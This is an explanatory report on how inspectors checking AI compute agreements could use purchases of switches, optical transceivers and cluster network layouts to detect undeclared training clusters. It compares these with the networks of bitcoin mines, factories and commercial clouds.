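# Networking equipment as evidence of hidden AI training clusters

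## The network inside a training cluster and why it is there

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would limit the computing power that a state or company may use to train a model, and other parties would have to verify the limit. Inspectors can visit declared data centres and check what the chips there are doing, but they also have to make sure that no large data centre is undeclared. Networking equipment (the switches, cards and cables that connect computers) could be evidence of an undeclared data centre.

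An inspector may suspect that a bitcoin mine is really a cluster of AI chips, run by a government that has promised to limit training. From outside, the cover story can be hard to disprove, because both kinds of site draw power at a steady rate day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents (as much computing capacity as 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips) at about 10 MW. It also cites an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A cluster could also be hidden in a factory. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) rates an ordinary industrial building as an easier hiding place than the sea floor, since the equipment arrives in ordinary shipments and the staff don't attract attention. Once the cluster is running, however, it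 may also be easier to find there than under water.

The inspector would like to find a feature that a training cluster needs and that a mine or a factory has no reason to have. The network inside the cluster is a candidate.

### From the chip to the cluster

A cluster trains AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia GPUs or Google TPUs. A server is a box that holds several accelerators, often eight, along with ordinary processors and memory, and a rack is a cabinet of servers. Network cards move data in and out of each server. Switches, boxes with many ports, receive data on one port and forward it through another. A large cluster has several layers of switches so that any server can send data to any other.

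Copper wire carries signals cheaply over a metre or so. Over longer distances, at the speeds clusters use, successive signals overlap, and strengthening them does not help because the overlap comes from how fast they are sent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that traced the supply chain for optical parts in 2026, describes the usual layout as copper within racks and optical fibre between them. Builders use copper where they can because an optical module draws roughly a hundred times as much power as a one-metre copper cable.

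Each end of a fibre link normally has an optical transceiver, a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. It contains a laser for the outgoing signal, a photodetector for the incoming one, and a processor that cleans up the electrical signals. A link therefore takes two transceivers, and link ends are a convenient unit for counting optical connections. Some newer switches use co-packaged optics, which place the optical parts inside the switch package. These switches have no ordinary transceivers to count, although their lasers still come in a separate plug-in module.

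Engineers distinguish two networks in a training cluster. The scale-up network joins the accelerators within a server or rack, mostly over copper; Nvidia's version is NVLink. The scale-out network joins servers or racks into one cluster, mostly over fibre between racks. It runs on fast Ethernet or on InfiniBand, a low-latency standard from supercomputing. The network equipment maker Nokia classifies the technologies in much the same way.

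Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, give a speed of about 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for NVLink on the A100, an accelerator several generations old. That figure adds both directions together, so the speed each way is about 300 GB/s. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) as a standard fast link in a data centre and note that many links exceed it. This figure is for one direction and equals 50 GB/s, since a byte is eight bits. If every accelerator has its own 400 Gb/s link, its scale-up connection is about six times as fast as its scale-out connection. Both connections are faster on newer hardware, so an inspector in 2026 should read these numbers as lower bounds.

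### One training step

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts in small steps. Training a frontier model with only one copy would take far too long, so developers run many copies, each spread over its own group of accelerators and fed a different share of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, Scher and Thiergart use a figure of 128 H100s per copy. In each step, which lasts 6.2 seconds, a copy processes 16 passages of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) each.

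During a training step, each copy of the model runs its text through the layers from first to last and measures the error in its predictions. It then works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and size of the correction that would reduce the error. The copies process different text, so their gradients differ. If each copy applied only its own corrections, the copies would soon drift apart into many mediocre models. Before changing any weights, the copies therefore average their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which gives every copy the same result. Each copy applies that average, and the next step begins.

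The simplest all-reduce goes through a central server. If the gradients take up G bytes, each copy sends G bytes and gets G bytes of averages back. That puts an enormous load on the centre, so real clusters often use other arrangements, such as a ring. N copies form a circle and cut their gradients into N pieces. In each round every copy passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. After N − 1 rounds each copy holds one finished piece, and another N − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces to everyone. Each copy sends

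2G × (N − 1) / N

bytes along the way, which is close to 2G for a large N. The ring costs each copy nearly twice the traffic of the central server but has no bottleneck in the middle.

There is also traffic inside each copy, because a large model does not fit into the memory of one accelerator. Developers divide it in three ways, usually in combination:

- **Tensor parallelism** splits the arithmetic of a single layer over several accelerators. They have to exchange partial results at every layer, so engineers try to keep this on the scale-up network.
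- **Pipeline parallelism** puts successive layers on different accelerators, which hand on the intermediate values for each token. On Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama this comes to about 4.3 GB per step, in each direction, at each hand-over point. The gradients come to 812 GB.
- **Expert parallelism** applies to models that contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for any one token. The experts sit on different accelerators, and the tokens have to travel to the right ones and back.

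Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the size of such groups at dozens to low hundreds of accelerators. Inference, or running a finished model for users, also needs these groups, but it doesn't need the all-reduce because each copy of the model can answer a question without data from the others.

### The size of the traffic

DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters. With one gradient per parameter and two bytes per gradient, the gradients take up 671 billion × 2 = 1.342 trillion bytes, or about 1.34 terabytes (TB). Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider ten seconds a reasonable length for a step. At that length, each copy of the model has to send about 134 GB/s on average and receive the same amount. For Llama, 812 GB every 6.2 seconds is nearly the same rate, 131 GB/s each way. Both estimates assume the central-server scheme and put the traffic on the order of 100 GB/s each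 way.

A good home internet connection might reach 500 megabits per second (0.0625 GB/s), which is also the speed Scher and Thiergart quote for a 5G phone. Sending one set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients over it would take about six hours, whereas a training step should last ten seconds and a training run has a great many steps.

The same line could easily carry the traffic from inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume at most about 10,000 tokens per second per accelerator and two bytes per token, so a copy of the model on 72 accelerators exchanges roughly 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s) with the outside. Training needs about 100,000 times as much. To an inspector, fast links within a single rack are therefore weak evidence of training, because a site that only serves a model has them too. A fast network that spans many racks is much stronger evidence.

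The two authors also measured the gap between training and inference traffic on a very small scale. They connected two servers, each with two A100s, by one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. When they trained language models across the pair, traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. When they generated text, images or video, it stayed below 1 MB/s, apart from a burst while the model loaded. Image generation came closest to that level, with peaks around 0.7 MB/s. A frontier cluster has far more than four accelerators, and the training set-up also sent the model's weights back and forth between the servers, which added to the traffic. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training produces more traffic between servers than of how much more.

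Llama's 131 GB/s is the traffic of a whole copy, which has 128 accelerators, so the average is only about 1 GB/s per accelerator. Each accelerator has its own 400 Gb/s link, which can carry 50 GB/s, so the gradients use about 2 percent of the network's capacity on average. The extra capacity is there mostly because gradients tend to travel in bursts, and accelerators that cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece may stand idle until a burst is over. At 50 GB/s, an accelerator can send its share, some 6.3 GB, in about an eighth of a second. At 1 GB/s, the transfer would last as long as the whole step, and training would take twice as long unless the cluster could calculate and transmit at the same time. The traffic inside each copy adds to this load.

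The calculation shows that an ordinary internet connection is thousands of times too slow for the usual kind of training. But this doesn't mean that a cluster needs every port its builders would normally install, and someone hiding a cluster might well accept slower training to use less networking equipment.

### The claim under test

The claim is that the network is the hardest feature of a training cluster to hide, because large-scale training needs this equipment and hardly anyone outside AI buys it.

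If a site's records show no fast switches or transceivers, that counts in the site's favour only if training really needs them. Low-communication training, in which groups of accelerators work separately and exchange updates only occasionally, casts doubt on that need. If the records do show such purchases, how much they count against the site depends on who else buys the same parts, and commercial cloud providers can be large customers. The number of parts matters in both cases, since a handful of switches proves little about a cluster of thousands of accelerators.

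People who design verification schemes have not paid this evidence much attention. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight detailed proposals for AI agreements into three groups: those that keep known chips from misuse, those that keep new chips from disappearing, and those that find hidden facilities. The measures for finding hidden facilities are these:

| Method | What it looks for | Proposals that include it, of eight |
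|---|---|---|
| Satellite surveillance | Buildings, cooling plant, heat | 6 |
| Aerial surveillance | The same, in finer detail | 5 |
| Power monitoring | A high, constant electrical load | 5 |
| Whistleblower protections | Insiders who report a violation | 5 |
| Human intelligence and interviews | Informants, inconsistent accounts | 4 |
| Cyber and signals intelligence | Communications and computer systems | 2 |
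| Monitoring of researchers' employment | Where people with the right skills work | 2 |
| Geophysical sensing | Physical traces such as vibration or sound | 1 |

For new chips, the proposals rely on production tracking, registries of chip locations, inspections of chip factories and export controls. Five of the eight also include limits on how fast known chips may exchange data over a network, which is a way to control a declared cluster. None of the survey's categories covers tracking networking equipment to find an undeclared one.

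This is partly because the categories are coarse. Some of the underlying proposals list up to a hundred measures, and three of the eight come close to the idea. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose searching customs data for sudden surges in "high-performance GPUs or other critical components", which could include switches but doesn't name them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that the suppliers of data centres could help to reveal hidden ones, and note that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips. They give this a few lines, among the measures they consider supplementary. Scher and Thiergart would monitor the supply chain for interconnect equipment, but only to make sure that nobody has tampered with the slow cables that an agreement would require.

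Networking equipment has been neglected for a defensible reason. Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should track the chips instead, because few companies can make them and a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips fairly easily. If verifiers could track chips from the factory onwards, monitoring purchases of switches and transceivers would add little. Those purchases become useful evidence when chips are already unaccounted for, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that as many as a million may be.

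## How to estimate the networking parts of a cluster

An inspector who suspects that a site holds 10,000 accelerators needs to know how many switches and transceivers to look for, and one who finds an order for 500 switches needs to estimate the size of the cluster they are meant for. Both calculations depend on the layout of the network, and most builders of training clusters start from a layout called a fat tree.

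### The fat tree

Suppose each accelerator has one port on the scale-out network and each switch has k ports. Up to k accelerators can share a single switch. A larger cluster needs two tiers of switches. The accelerators plug into leaf switches, and spine switches connect the leaves. Each leaf uses half its ports for accelerators and the other half for links to the spine.

For N accelerators, the parts add up as follows. Each leaf serves k/2 accelerators, so there are 2N/k leaves. The leaves have as many links going up as coming down, which makes N links to the spine. A spine switch uses all its k ports for these links, so there are N/k spine switches. In total the network has

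3N/k switches, 2N links and 4N link ends.

Every leaf switch must connect to every spine switch, and a spine switch has only k ports, so the network can have at most k leaves. Each leaf connects up to k/2 accelerators, which limits the network to k²/2 accelerators.

Beyond that size the builder adds a third tier. The middle switches now also keep half their ports for links upward, and only the top switches use all their ports downward. That takes 2N/k leaves, 2N/k middle switches and N/k top switches, or

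5N/k switches, 3N links and 6N link ends.

The limit rises to k³/4 accelerators. A fourth tier would add another 2N/k switches and 2N link ends.

A network like this is non-blocking, which means any half of the accelerators can all send data to the other half at full speed at the same time. This works because every switch below the top layer has at least as much capacity to the layer above it as to the layer below.

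With 64-port switches, two tiers serve up to 2,048 accelerators and three tiers up to 65,536. Here are two clusters, one in each range:

| | 1,024 accelerators | 16,384 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | 2 | 3 |
| Leaf switches | 32 | 512 |
| Middle switches | none | 512 |
| Top (spine) switches | 16 | 256 |
| All switches | 48 | 1,280 |
| Links | 2,048 | 49,152 |
| Link ends | 4,096 | 98,304 |

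The larger cluster has 16 times as many accelerators but nearly 27 times as many switches, because it has an extra tier of them. Builders try hard to avoid that tier, and they have two good ways to do so.

One way to need fewer switches is to buy bigger ones. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) gives the example of a 102.4 terabit-per-second (Tb/s) switch that can be set up with 64 ports of 1.6 Tb/s, 256 ports of 400 Gb/s or 512 ports of 200 Gb/s. At 400 Gb/s, k is 256 and two tiers are enough for 32,768 accelerators. The cluster of 16,384 then needs 192 switches and 65,536 link ends. An inspector looking for 1,280 switches could easily overlook this cluster, so the switch model's port count matters as much as the number of switches.

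The other way is to divide the network into planes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes servers with eight accelerators and eight network cards, where each card connects to a separate two-tier network. With 64-port switches, each of these eight planes can connect 2,048 accelerators, so together they connect 16,384 using 768 switches. To send data to another plane, an accelerator passes it over the scale-up network to a neighbour in its own server, which forwards it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators with both layouts and processed 272.8 billion tokens a day with planes and 272.5 billion without, so using fewer switches did not slow training at that size. The company never built the full version and cites policy and regulatory constraints for deploying just over two thousand accelerators.

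The three-tier count is therefore a high estimate for 16,384 accelerators, and a well-designed network could have a third fewer link ends. Inspectors who borrow counts from engineering papers should also check what those counts include. The DeepSeek comparison lists 2,048 links for a two-tier network of 2,048 accelerators. That figure can only cover the links between switches, so the accelerators' own links must be added.

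### From link ends to modules

Purchase records list transceiver modules, and there are usually fewer modules than link ends because one module can have two ports and serve two links. Nvidia's *Major Components*, a parts list for customers, covers 127 servers with eight B200 accelerators each, 1,016 in all. The network for training has 48 switches with 64 ports each and 2,044 cables. The formula gives 47.6 switches and 2,032 links, and most of the small difference comes from a few management machines on the same network. The list has only 2,048 modules for these cables, about half the number of link ends, because nearly all the modules have two ports. Nvidia's list for the older H200 is almost identical.

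Builders sometimes use single-port modules in the servers instead of twin-port ones. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes servers with eight single-port modules, and a variant for customers such as Microsoft and OpenAI that needs only four twin-port modules. For a cluster of 98,304 accelerators, the variant halves the number of server-side modules from 98,304 to 49,152. With twin-port modules everywhere, a cluster needs 2 modules per accelerator if its network has two tiers and 3 if it has three. With single-port modules in the servers, it needs 2.5 and 3.5 respectively.

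Other published ratios may look lower than these because they leave out some parts. For example, the industry site BestHub gives 1.5 modules per accelerator for two tiers and 2.5 for three, which matches a count of only the twin-port modules in the switches.

Copper cables lower the number further. They reach about 3 metres, which is enough to connect servers to leaf switches in the same rack without optics. Patel and Nishball estimate that copper makes up 25 to 33 percent of the network in this layout. The usual alternative connects each of a server's eight accelerators to a different leaf switch. Distant accelerators can then often reach each other through a single switch, but most of those switches are too far from the server for copper.

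A three-tier network for 16,384 accelerators has 98,304 link ends, which can thus require 57,344 modules, 49,152 modules or, with copper on the lowest links, 32,768. Orders and customs entries may well also list some optics as cables. For example, Nvidia's list includes 254 active optical cables for a management network, which have transceivers permanently attached at both ends.

According to Patel and Nishball, "multi-mode" modules reach about 50 metres, while "single-mode" modules reach from 500 metres to 2 kilometres and can cost 2.5 times as much. A large order for single-mode modules suggests a big hall or several buildings, though some builders use them throughout.

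### Large clusters with thinner networks

Meta's Research SuperCluster has 16,000 A100s on an InfiniBand network, according to Meta (2023). BestHub puts the network at 2,000 switches and 48,000 links, or 6 link ends per accelerator. The three-tier formula gives exactly these numbers for 40-port switches, and 16,000 accelerators is the most that such a network can hold. Because the match is exact, somebody may have calculated BestHub's figures from the formula, so they are weak evidence of what Meta bought.

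Builders of newer and larger clusters usually oversubscribe the network, giving some switches less capacity upward than downward. Lockwood, in *Meta's H100 clusters*, describes clusters of about 24,000 accelerators in pods of 3,072. The network is roughly non-blocking within a pod but has only a seventh of that capacity between pods. The top tier therefore needs N/7 links instead of the N in a full fat tree, and the total falls from 6 link ends per accelerator to about 4.3. The leaf switches sit in the same racks as the servers, and if Meta connected the two with copper, only about 2.3 optical link ends per accelerator remain.

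Meta built one of these clusters on Ethernet, using Arista switches and the Wedge400 and Minipack2 designs (Meta, 2024). Searching only for InfiniBand equipment would have missed it.

Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that nobody builds a full fat tree for a very large cluster, because the fourth tier makes the optics too expensive. They describe an alternative with four pods of 24,576 H100s, each with a non-blocking three-tier network, joined by a fourth tier with a seventh of the capacity. The formula gives about 6.3 link ends per accelerator for this design, compared with 8 for a full four-tier tree. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) calculates that a full four-tier tree at a still larger scale would need 87,500 switches and 2.4 million links between them. The formulas reproduce both figures for 800,000 ports on 64-port switches. The paper's proposal to combine planes with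 further subdivision cuts the cost of links by 66 percent.

Some builders connect their pods through the front-end network, the ordinary Ethernet that servers use to load data. Patel and Nishball report that one major firm trains across several InfiniBand islands this way. The equipment between the islands then looks like that of any large data centre.

Oversubscription is also possible in a small cluster. If the leaf switches in a two-tier network of N accelerators have r times as much capacity downward as upward, the network has 2N(1 + 1/r) link ends. In an example from *RailX* (2025) with 64-port switches, a 3:1 ratio raises the maximum size of a two-tier network from 2,048 accelerators to 3,072. Both versions have 8,192 link ends, so you can't tell from that number alone which one a buyer has built. But the non-blocking version needs 96 switches and 2,048 network cards, while the oversubscribed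 one needs 80 switches and 3,072 cards.

DeepSeek's older cluster, Fire-Flyer, shows how low the count can go. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers, with roughly one network port per server rather than per accelerator. The servers and storage share two networks of 800 ports each, and the whole cluster needs 122 switches. Another design in the paper's comparison needs 1,320 switches, close to what the three-tier formula gives for 10,000 accelerators with one port each on 40-port switches. Two full networks of 800 ports each have about 6,400 link ends, or 0.6 per accelerator.

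A network this thin could carry the gradient traffic of a frontier model such as Llama 3.1 405B. Averaged over a training step, that model produced about 1 GB/s of this traffic per accelerator, and eight accelerators sharing a 400 Gb/s port have 6.25 GB/s each. The burst at the end of each 6.2-second step would last about a second, compared with an eighth of a second if every accelerator had its own port. Models with many experts would slow down more, because their tokens constantly travel between servers. Still, a builder who wants to keep the switch order small could accept the slowdown.

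### Fibre inside the scale-up network

The count so far leaves out the scale-up network, which is mostly copper. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators, uses 5,184 copper cables for it. These cables don't reduce demand for transceivers, though some investors expected them to when Nvidia announced the rack in 2024. Patel and Nishball (2024) explain in *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* that the rack still has 72 scale-out ports, one for each accelerator, as in older servers. A buyer can leave those ports empty only if the cluster is a single rack.

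Current designs support this. A Cisco reference design updated in August 2026 connects 1,152 accelerators in 16 racks of the newer GB300 version, and its training network needs 2.5 modules per accelerator. Cisco recommends a second plane, which raises the figure to 4, so that no single failure can cut off an accelerator. For one plane, the design uses 41 switches instead of the 27 the formula suggests, because the leaf switches have many empty ports.

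Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, by contrast, joins 384 Ascend accelerators in one scale-up network that fills 16 racks, which are too far apart for copper cables. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of the 48 servers has seven switch chips, each with 16 links to a second tier of switches. That makes 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links.

Doubling that number would overcount the modules, because each fibre connection evidently carries two of the links in Huawei's description. According to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Inside Huawei Atlas 900A3 SuperPoD (CM384) Supernode Wiring Scheme*, each server has 56 optical ports for the scale-up network, which makes 2,688 fibre connections. With a module at both ends of each connection, the network needs 5,376 modules. Each server has eight more ports for the scale-out network, and 384 accelerators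 on two tiers need 4 × 384 = 1,536 modules. The total is 6,912, the figure that Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) give for the whole system in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. BestHub divides the total in the same way. The module counts come from outside analysts, but they fit the wiring that Huawei's engineers describe.

That is 18 modules per accelerator, nine times as many as in Nvidia's parts list. The gap is wider relative to computing capacity. Patel and colleagues put the whole system at 300 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second), which is about 300 H100-equivalents, so it uses some 23 modules for each. A hidden cluster of Huawei's machines would therefore leave a much larger trail of optical parts than one of Nvidia's, but that trail may not be visible, because Patel and colleagues count networking equipment among the things China can make at home.

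Google's TPUs are at the other end of the range. Patel and Nishball describe pods of up to 8,960 chips in racks of 64, with optical circuit switches between the racks. These switches redirect light without converting it to an electrical signal, so they need no transceivers. If the 64 chips form a cube with four along each edge, and one link leaves the rack from each chip on each face, then 6 × 16 = 96 links leave the rack, or 1.5 per chip. Each link needs a transceiver only at the rack's end. This count leaves out Google's front-end network, which training runs use when they span several pods.

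The designs compare as follows. The figures in the last four rows are calculations from the published layouts.

| Design | Accelerators | Optical parts | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX B200 | 1,016 | 2,048 modules | 2.0 |
| Cisco GB300, one plane | 1,152 | 2,880 modules | 2.5 |
| Cisco GB300, two planes | 1,152 | 4,608 modules | 4.0 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 6,912 modules | 18 |
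| Meta H100, no copper | 24,576 | 105,000 link ends | 4.3 |
| Four pods of H100s, no copper | 98,304 | 618,000 link ends | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek Fire-Flyer, no copper | 10,000 | 6,400 link ends | 0.6 |
| Google TPU pod | 8,960 | 13,440 link ends | 1.5 |

### Storage and spares

A cluster also needs fast access to its training data, and many builders use a separate network for this. In Nvidia's parts list, this network adds 16 switches to the 48 for training. It also adds 498 cables, or about one more link end per accelerator. Cisco's complete list for 1,152 accelerators, including storage and management, has 4.1 modules per accelerator with one training plane and 5.6 with two. An inspector who finds all the modules at such a site with one plane, but assumes they belong to the training network, will overestimate the cluster's size by more than half.

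Spares push the estimate in the same direction. Patel and Nishball assume that the link between an accelerator and its leaf switch fails once in five years on average. At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 such links has about 20,000 failures a year, or one every 26 minutes, and a cluster with 16,384 accelerators has about 3,300 a year, or nine a day. Not every failure requires a new module, since a restart sometimes fixes the link and the fault may be in the network card. But operators have to keep spare parts on site, and over several years they may well buy noticeably more modules than the cluster uses at any one time. A series of small repeat orders would be a sign that somebody is running the equipment and not just storing it.

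### Inside the transceiver

Besides the laser, the photodetector and the signal processor, a transceiver contains an amplifier and a small microcontroller. The amplifier boosts the faint current from the photodetector so that the signal processor can read it. The microcontroller sets the laser, controls the signal processor and communicates with the switch. According to ChinaTalk, the signal processor uses about half of the transceiver's power to repair the loss in the electrical signal over the short distance from the switch chip. Lasers need indium phosphide because silicon tends to give off energy as heat rather than light.

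Counting lasers, signal processors or microcontrollers is a poor substitute for counting modules. Older designs use one laser for each lane of data, but newer ones, which put much of the optics on a silicon chip, use one laser for several lanes. The CloudMatrix modules are a "linear" type without a signal processor. Every plug-in module contains a microcontroller, but so do many other products.

Co-packaged optics change the parts count because the switches use separate units with fewer, more powerful lasers instead of plug-in transceivers. Nvidia markets these switches as a way to build large clusters without being limited by the number and power draw of transceivers. This is a vendor's claim, but it fits the design.

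The three-tier cluster of 16,384 accelerators has 98,304 link ends, with 81,920 on switches and 16,384 on network cards. If all the switches have co-packaged optics, only the network cards still need plug-in transceivers, and if the lowest links are also copper, the cluster needs none. The inspector then has to look for the 1,280 switches and their laser units. The formula still gives the number of switches, but the inspector can make an estimate from laser units only if they know how many each switch model takes.

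Co-packaged optics could help or hinder an inspector. A switch with built-in optics is expensive and specialised, so it is harder to explain away than a box of transceivers. But there are far fewer items to find, so missing a single shipment matters more. ChinaTalk also notes that servicing is much more expensive with co-packaged optics, and a cluster that uses them would generate fewer routine orders for replacement transceivers.

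### Working backwards

Suppose that records show a buyer with 60,000 optical link ends at 400 Gb/s, for instance as 30,000 twin-port modules. The size of the cluster depends on the network the buyer has in mind:

| Network | Optical link ends per accelerator | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 18 | 3,300 |
| Two tiers, two planes to each accelerator | 8 | 7,500 |
| Three tiers and a storage network | 7 | 8,600 |
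| Three tiers | 6 | 10,000 |
| Three tiers, a seventh of the capacity at the top | 4.3 | 14,000 |
| Two tiers, with large switches or separate planes | 4 | 15,000 |
| The same, with copper on the lowest links | 2 | 30,000 |
| One port per server, as in Fire-Flyer | 0.6 | 94,000 |

The largest figure is 28 times the smallest. If the buyer has nothing to hide and uses Nvidia hardware, 7,500 to 15,000 is a reasonable guess. A buyer who wants to hide the cluster has a motive to choose the designs at the bottom of the table, which connect more accelerators with the same parts. The ordinary ratios will therefore tend to underestimate the clusters an inspector is looking for.

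Other purchases don't narrow the range much. With 64-port switches and 60,000 link ends, a three-tier network has 10,000 accelerators and 781 switches, while a two-tier network with planes has 15,000 accelerators and 703 switches. The two-tier network has 50 percent more accelerators but only about 10 percent fewer switches, a difference that spares and empty ports can easily account for.

Network cards are more informative, because their number doesn't depend on the tiers: there would be 10,000 in one case and 15,000 in the other. But cards often arrive inside the servers, with no separate record. Their number also reflects ports rather than accelerators, so in a cluster like Fire-Flyer, 15,000 cards could serve close to 100,000 accelerators. To tell these cases apart, the inspector needs to know the server type or have an independent figure for the accelerators, such as the site's own declaration.

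## What bitcoin mines, factories and commercial clouds buy instead

Bitcoin mines and factories have networks too, but slow ones, while a commercial cloud buys almost the same equipment as a training cluster.

### Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a public ledger, and whoever adds a block earns new coins. To add one, a miner must find a number that, combined with a summary of the block and scrambled by a mathematical function (a hash), gives a result below a set target. Miners search by trial and error, and Bitmain's S21 mining machine makes 200 trillion attempts per second.

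A single machine could wait years for a reward, so miners join pools and divide the income by the work each contributes. *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol* (Recabarren and Carbunar, 2017) describes how machines and pools communicate. Under Stratum, the pool sends each machine a job, and the machine searches on its own. It sends back "shares", near misses that meet an easier target and prove the machine is working.

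These messages are tiny. Stratum V2's *SV2 in Detail* puts the average message at about 100 bytes in the original Stratum protocol and 48 bytes in V2, its successor. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Stratum mining protocol*, a job contains the hash of the previous block, two pieces of a payment transaction, a short list of further hashes and a few settings. A share contains the machine's name, the job's number, the time and two numbers from the search.

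Bitcoin mining machines don't need to exchange data with one another. Under the protocol, the pool gives each connection its own starting value, so no two machines try the same combinations. A machine that has tried every number changes another field in the job and continues.

Faster mining machines don't need more network traffic, because pools can make shares harder to find. At the lowest standard difficulty, a share takes 2³² (about 4.3 billion) attempts on average, so an S21 would find some 46,600 shares per second. To get one share every ten seconds instead, a pool sets the difficulty to about 466,000, and the S21 then sends roughly 10 bytes per second.

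Recabarren and Carbunar collected 138 MB of Stratum traffic, including 13 days of traffic from one older Bitmain machine. Even if that machine had accounted for all 138 MB in those 13 days, its traffic would have averaged only about 120 bytes per second in both directions combined.

Bitcoin mining machines have slow network ports. Bitmain's *S21, Specifications* lists a 10 or 100 Mb/s RJ45 Ethernet socket, and the *S21 Pro Product Manual* (2025) lists the same socket for a faster model. An S21 draws 3,500 watts, so a 10 MW mine can power about 2,860 of them, ignoring cooling. If every machine used its port at full speed, the total would be 286 Gb/s, less than a single 400 Gb/s link in a training cluster can carry. The machines actually exchange 120 bytes per second each with the mining pool, or about 340 kB/s in total.

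The mine still needs 60 switches, with 48 ports each, to connect its 2,860 machines. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would draw about the same power and need only 117 switches, if they were large 256-port models arranged in two tiers. An inspector who counts switches without checking their speed could easily mistake one site for the other. A mine may also have some optical transceivers, because copper Ethernet cables reach only about 100 metres and its sheds can be further apart. But 1 or 10 Gb/s is enough for those links, so the mine would have no use for modules of 400 Gb/s or more.

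Inspectors could also check mining traffic from outside the site. Recabarren and Carbunar showed that somebody who sees only the timing of a miner's messages, for example in an internet provider's logs, can estimate the miner's earnings even if the messages are encrypted. They wanted to expose a risk to miners' privacy, but inspectors could use the same method to check whether a supposed 10 MW mine makes close to 570 quadrillion attempts per second.

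An operator could defeat the check by passing on messages from machines elsewhere. Stratum V2 makes this simpler, since it lets many machines share one connection through an intermediate server. A site with no other heavy external traffic could still be training a model, because the heavy traffic of training stays inside the building. By Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, one copy of the model on 128 H100s receives text at 45 kB/s during training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need about 3.5 MB/s, which a home internet connection can carry. The operator could also bring in the text on disks.

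### Mines with graphics cards

Some mines used graphics cards instead of bitcoin machines, mainly to mine Ethereum, which stopped using mining in September 2022. These mines are harder to distinguish from AI clusters by their chips, many of which can also run AI models. But their networks were no better than a bitcoin mine's, because Ethereum miners also used Stratum and each card only had to receive jobs and return results.

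Builders also saved money on PCIe, the connection between a card and its computer. PCIe consists of parallel lanes, and a card for AI work normally has 16. Mining rigs often had six or more cards in one cheap computer, with one lane per card. A third-generation lane carries about 1 GB/s in each direction, and older lanes carry less. The A100s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used had about 32 GB/s, and even this was slow for a training server because their version of the chip had no NVLink.

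A former GPU mine could serve small models that fit on one card. Loading a 16 GB model over a single lane takes about 16 seconds, and after that the card needs little data from outside. But the mine's network would be too slow to train a large model across the cards. If six cards share a computer with a 1 Gb/s network port, each gets about 0.02 GB/s, a fiftieth of the average bandwidth each accelerator needs to exchange Llama's gradients. To turn the mine into a training cluster, an operator would have to replace the computers and the whole network, and probably the cards too, since most have little memory.

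### Smelters and factories

An aluminium smelter draws a large, steady amount of power, like a data centre. Its control network connects sensors, motors and valves to their controllers. The messages are short, and delivering them on time matters more than carrying many of them.

Industrial networks are slow by data centre standards. PROFIBUS, an older standard, reaches 12 Mb/s, and the widely used PROFINET and EtherCAT usually run over 100 Mb/s Ethernet. A controller that reads 500 sensors a hundred times per second, with 100 bytes per message, would receive 40 Mb/s, which fits through one 100 Mb/s port.

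Some factory equipment needs faster links. Cameras that check products for defects may need 1 to 10 Gb/s each, and the links between halls or to the server room can be faster still. A plant might also use AI to analyse the camera images, but a few accelerators in one server can do this without a scale-out network. The most plausible innocent explanation for a large order of fast optics is an engineering computing centre, since carmakers and others run simulations on InfiniBand clusters. Such a centre is itself a data centre, however, and an inspector can ask to see it.

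### Mines that turn to AI openly

Some bitcoin miners have openly moved into AI. Core Scientific, an American mining company, agreed in 2024 to house accelerators for the cloud company CoreWeave. IREN, which also started in bitcoin, has bought accelerators and rents them out itself. Mining companies are attractive partners because they already have large grid connections, which can take years to obtain.

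Most of the rest has to be new if accelerators replace the mining machines. Bitmain rates its S21 mining machine for air between 0 and 45 °C and humidity up to 90 percent, so a shed with fans is enough. Racks of modern accelerators usually need chilled air or liquid cooling, and the customers who use them expect backup power, which a miner can do without. The old network is useless except perhaps for managing the equipment. If each accelerator has its own 400 Gb/s link, the 10,000 that could replace 2,860 mining machines have a total port capacity of 4 million Gb/s, about 14,000 times that of the mining machines' ports.

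These conversions weaken the evidence from purchases. A pure bitcoin mine has no good reason to buy fast optics, but an inspector should expect them at a site with an announced AI business, so the quantity is what matters there. A three-tier network for 10,000 accelerators takes about 30,000 twin-port modules, plus some for storage and spares. If the operator declares 10,000 accelerators and buys 90,000 modules, the difference needs an explanation.

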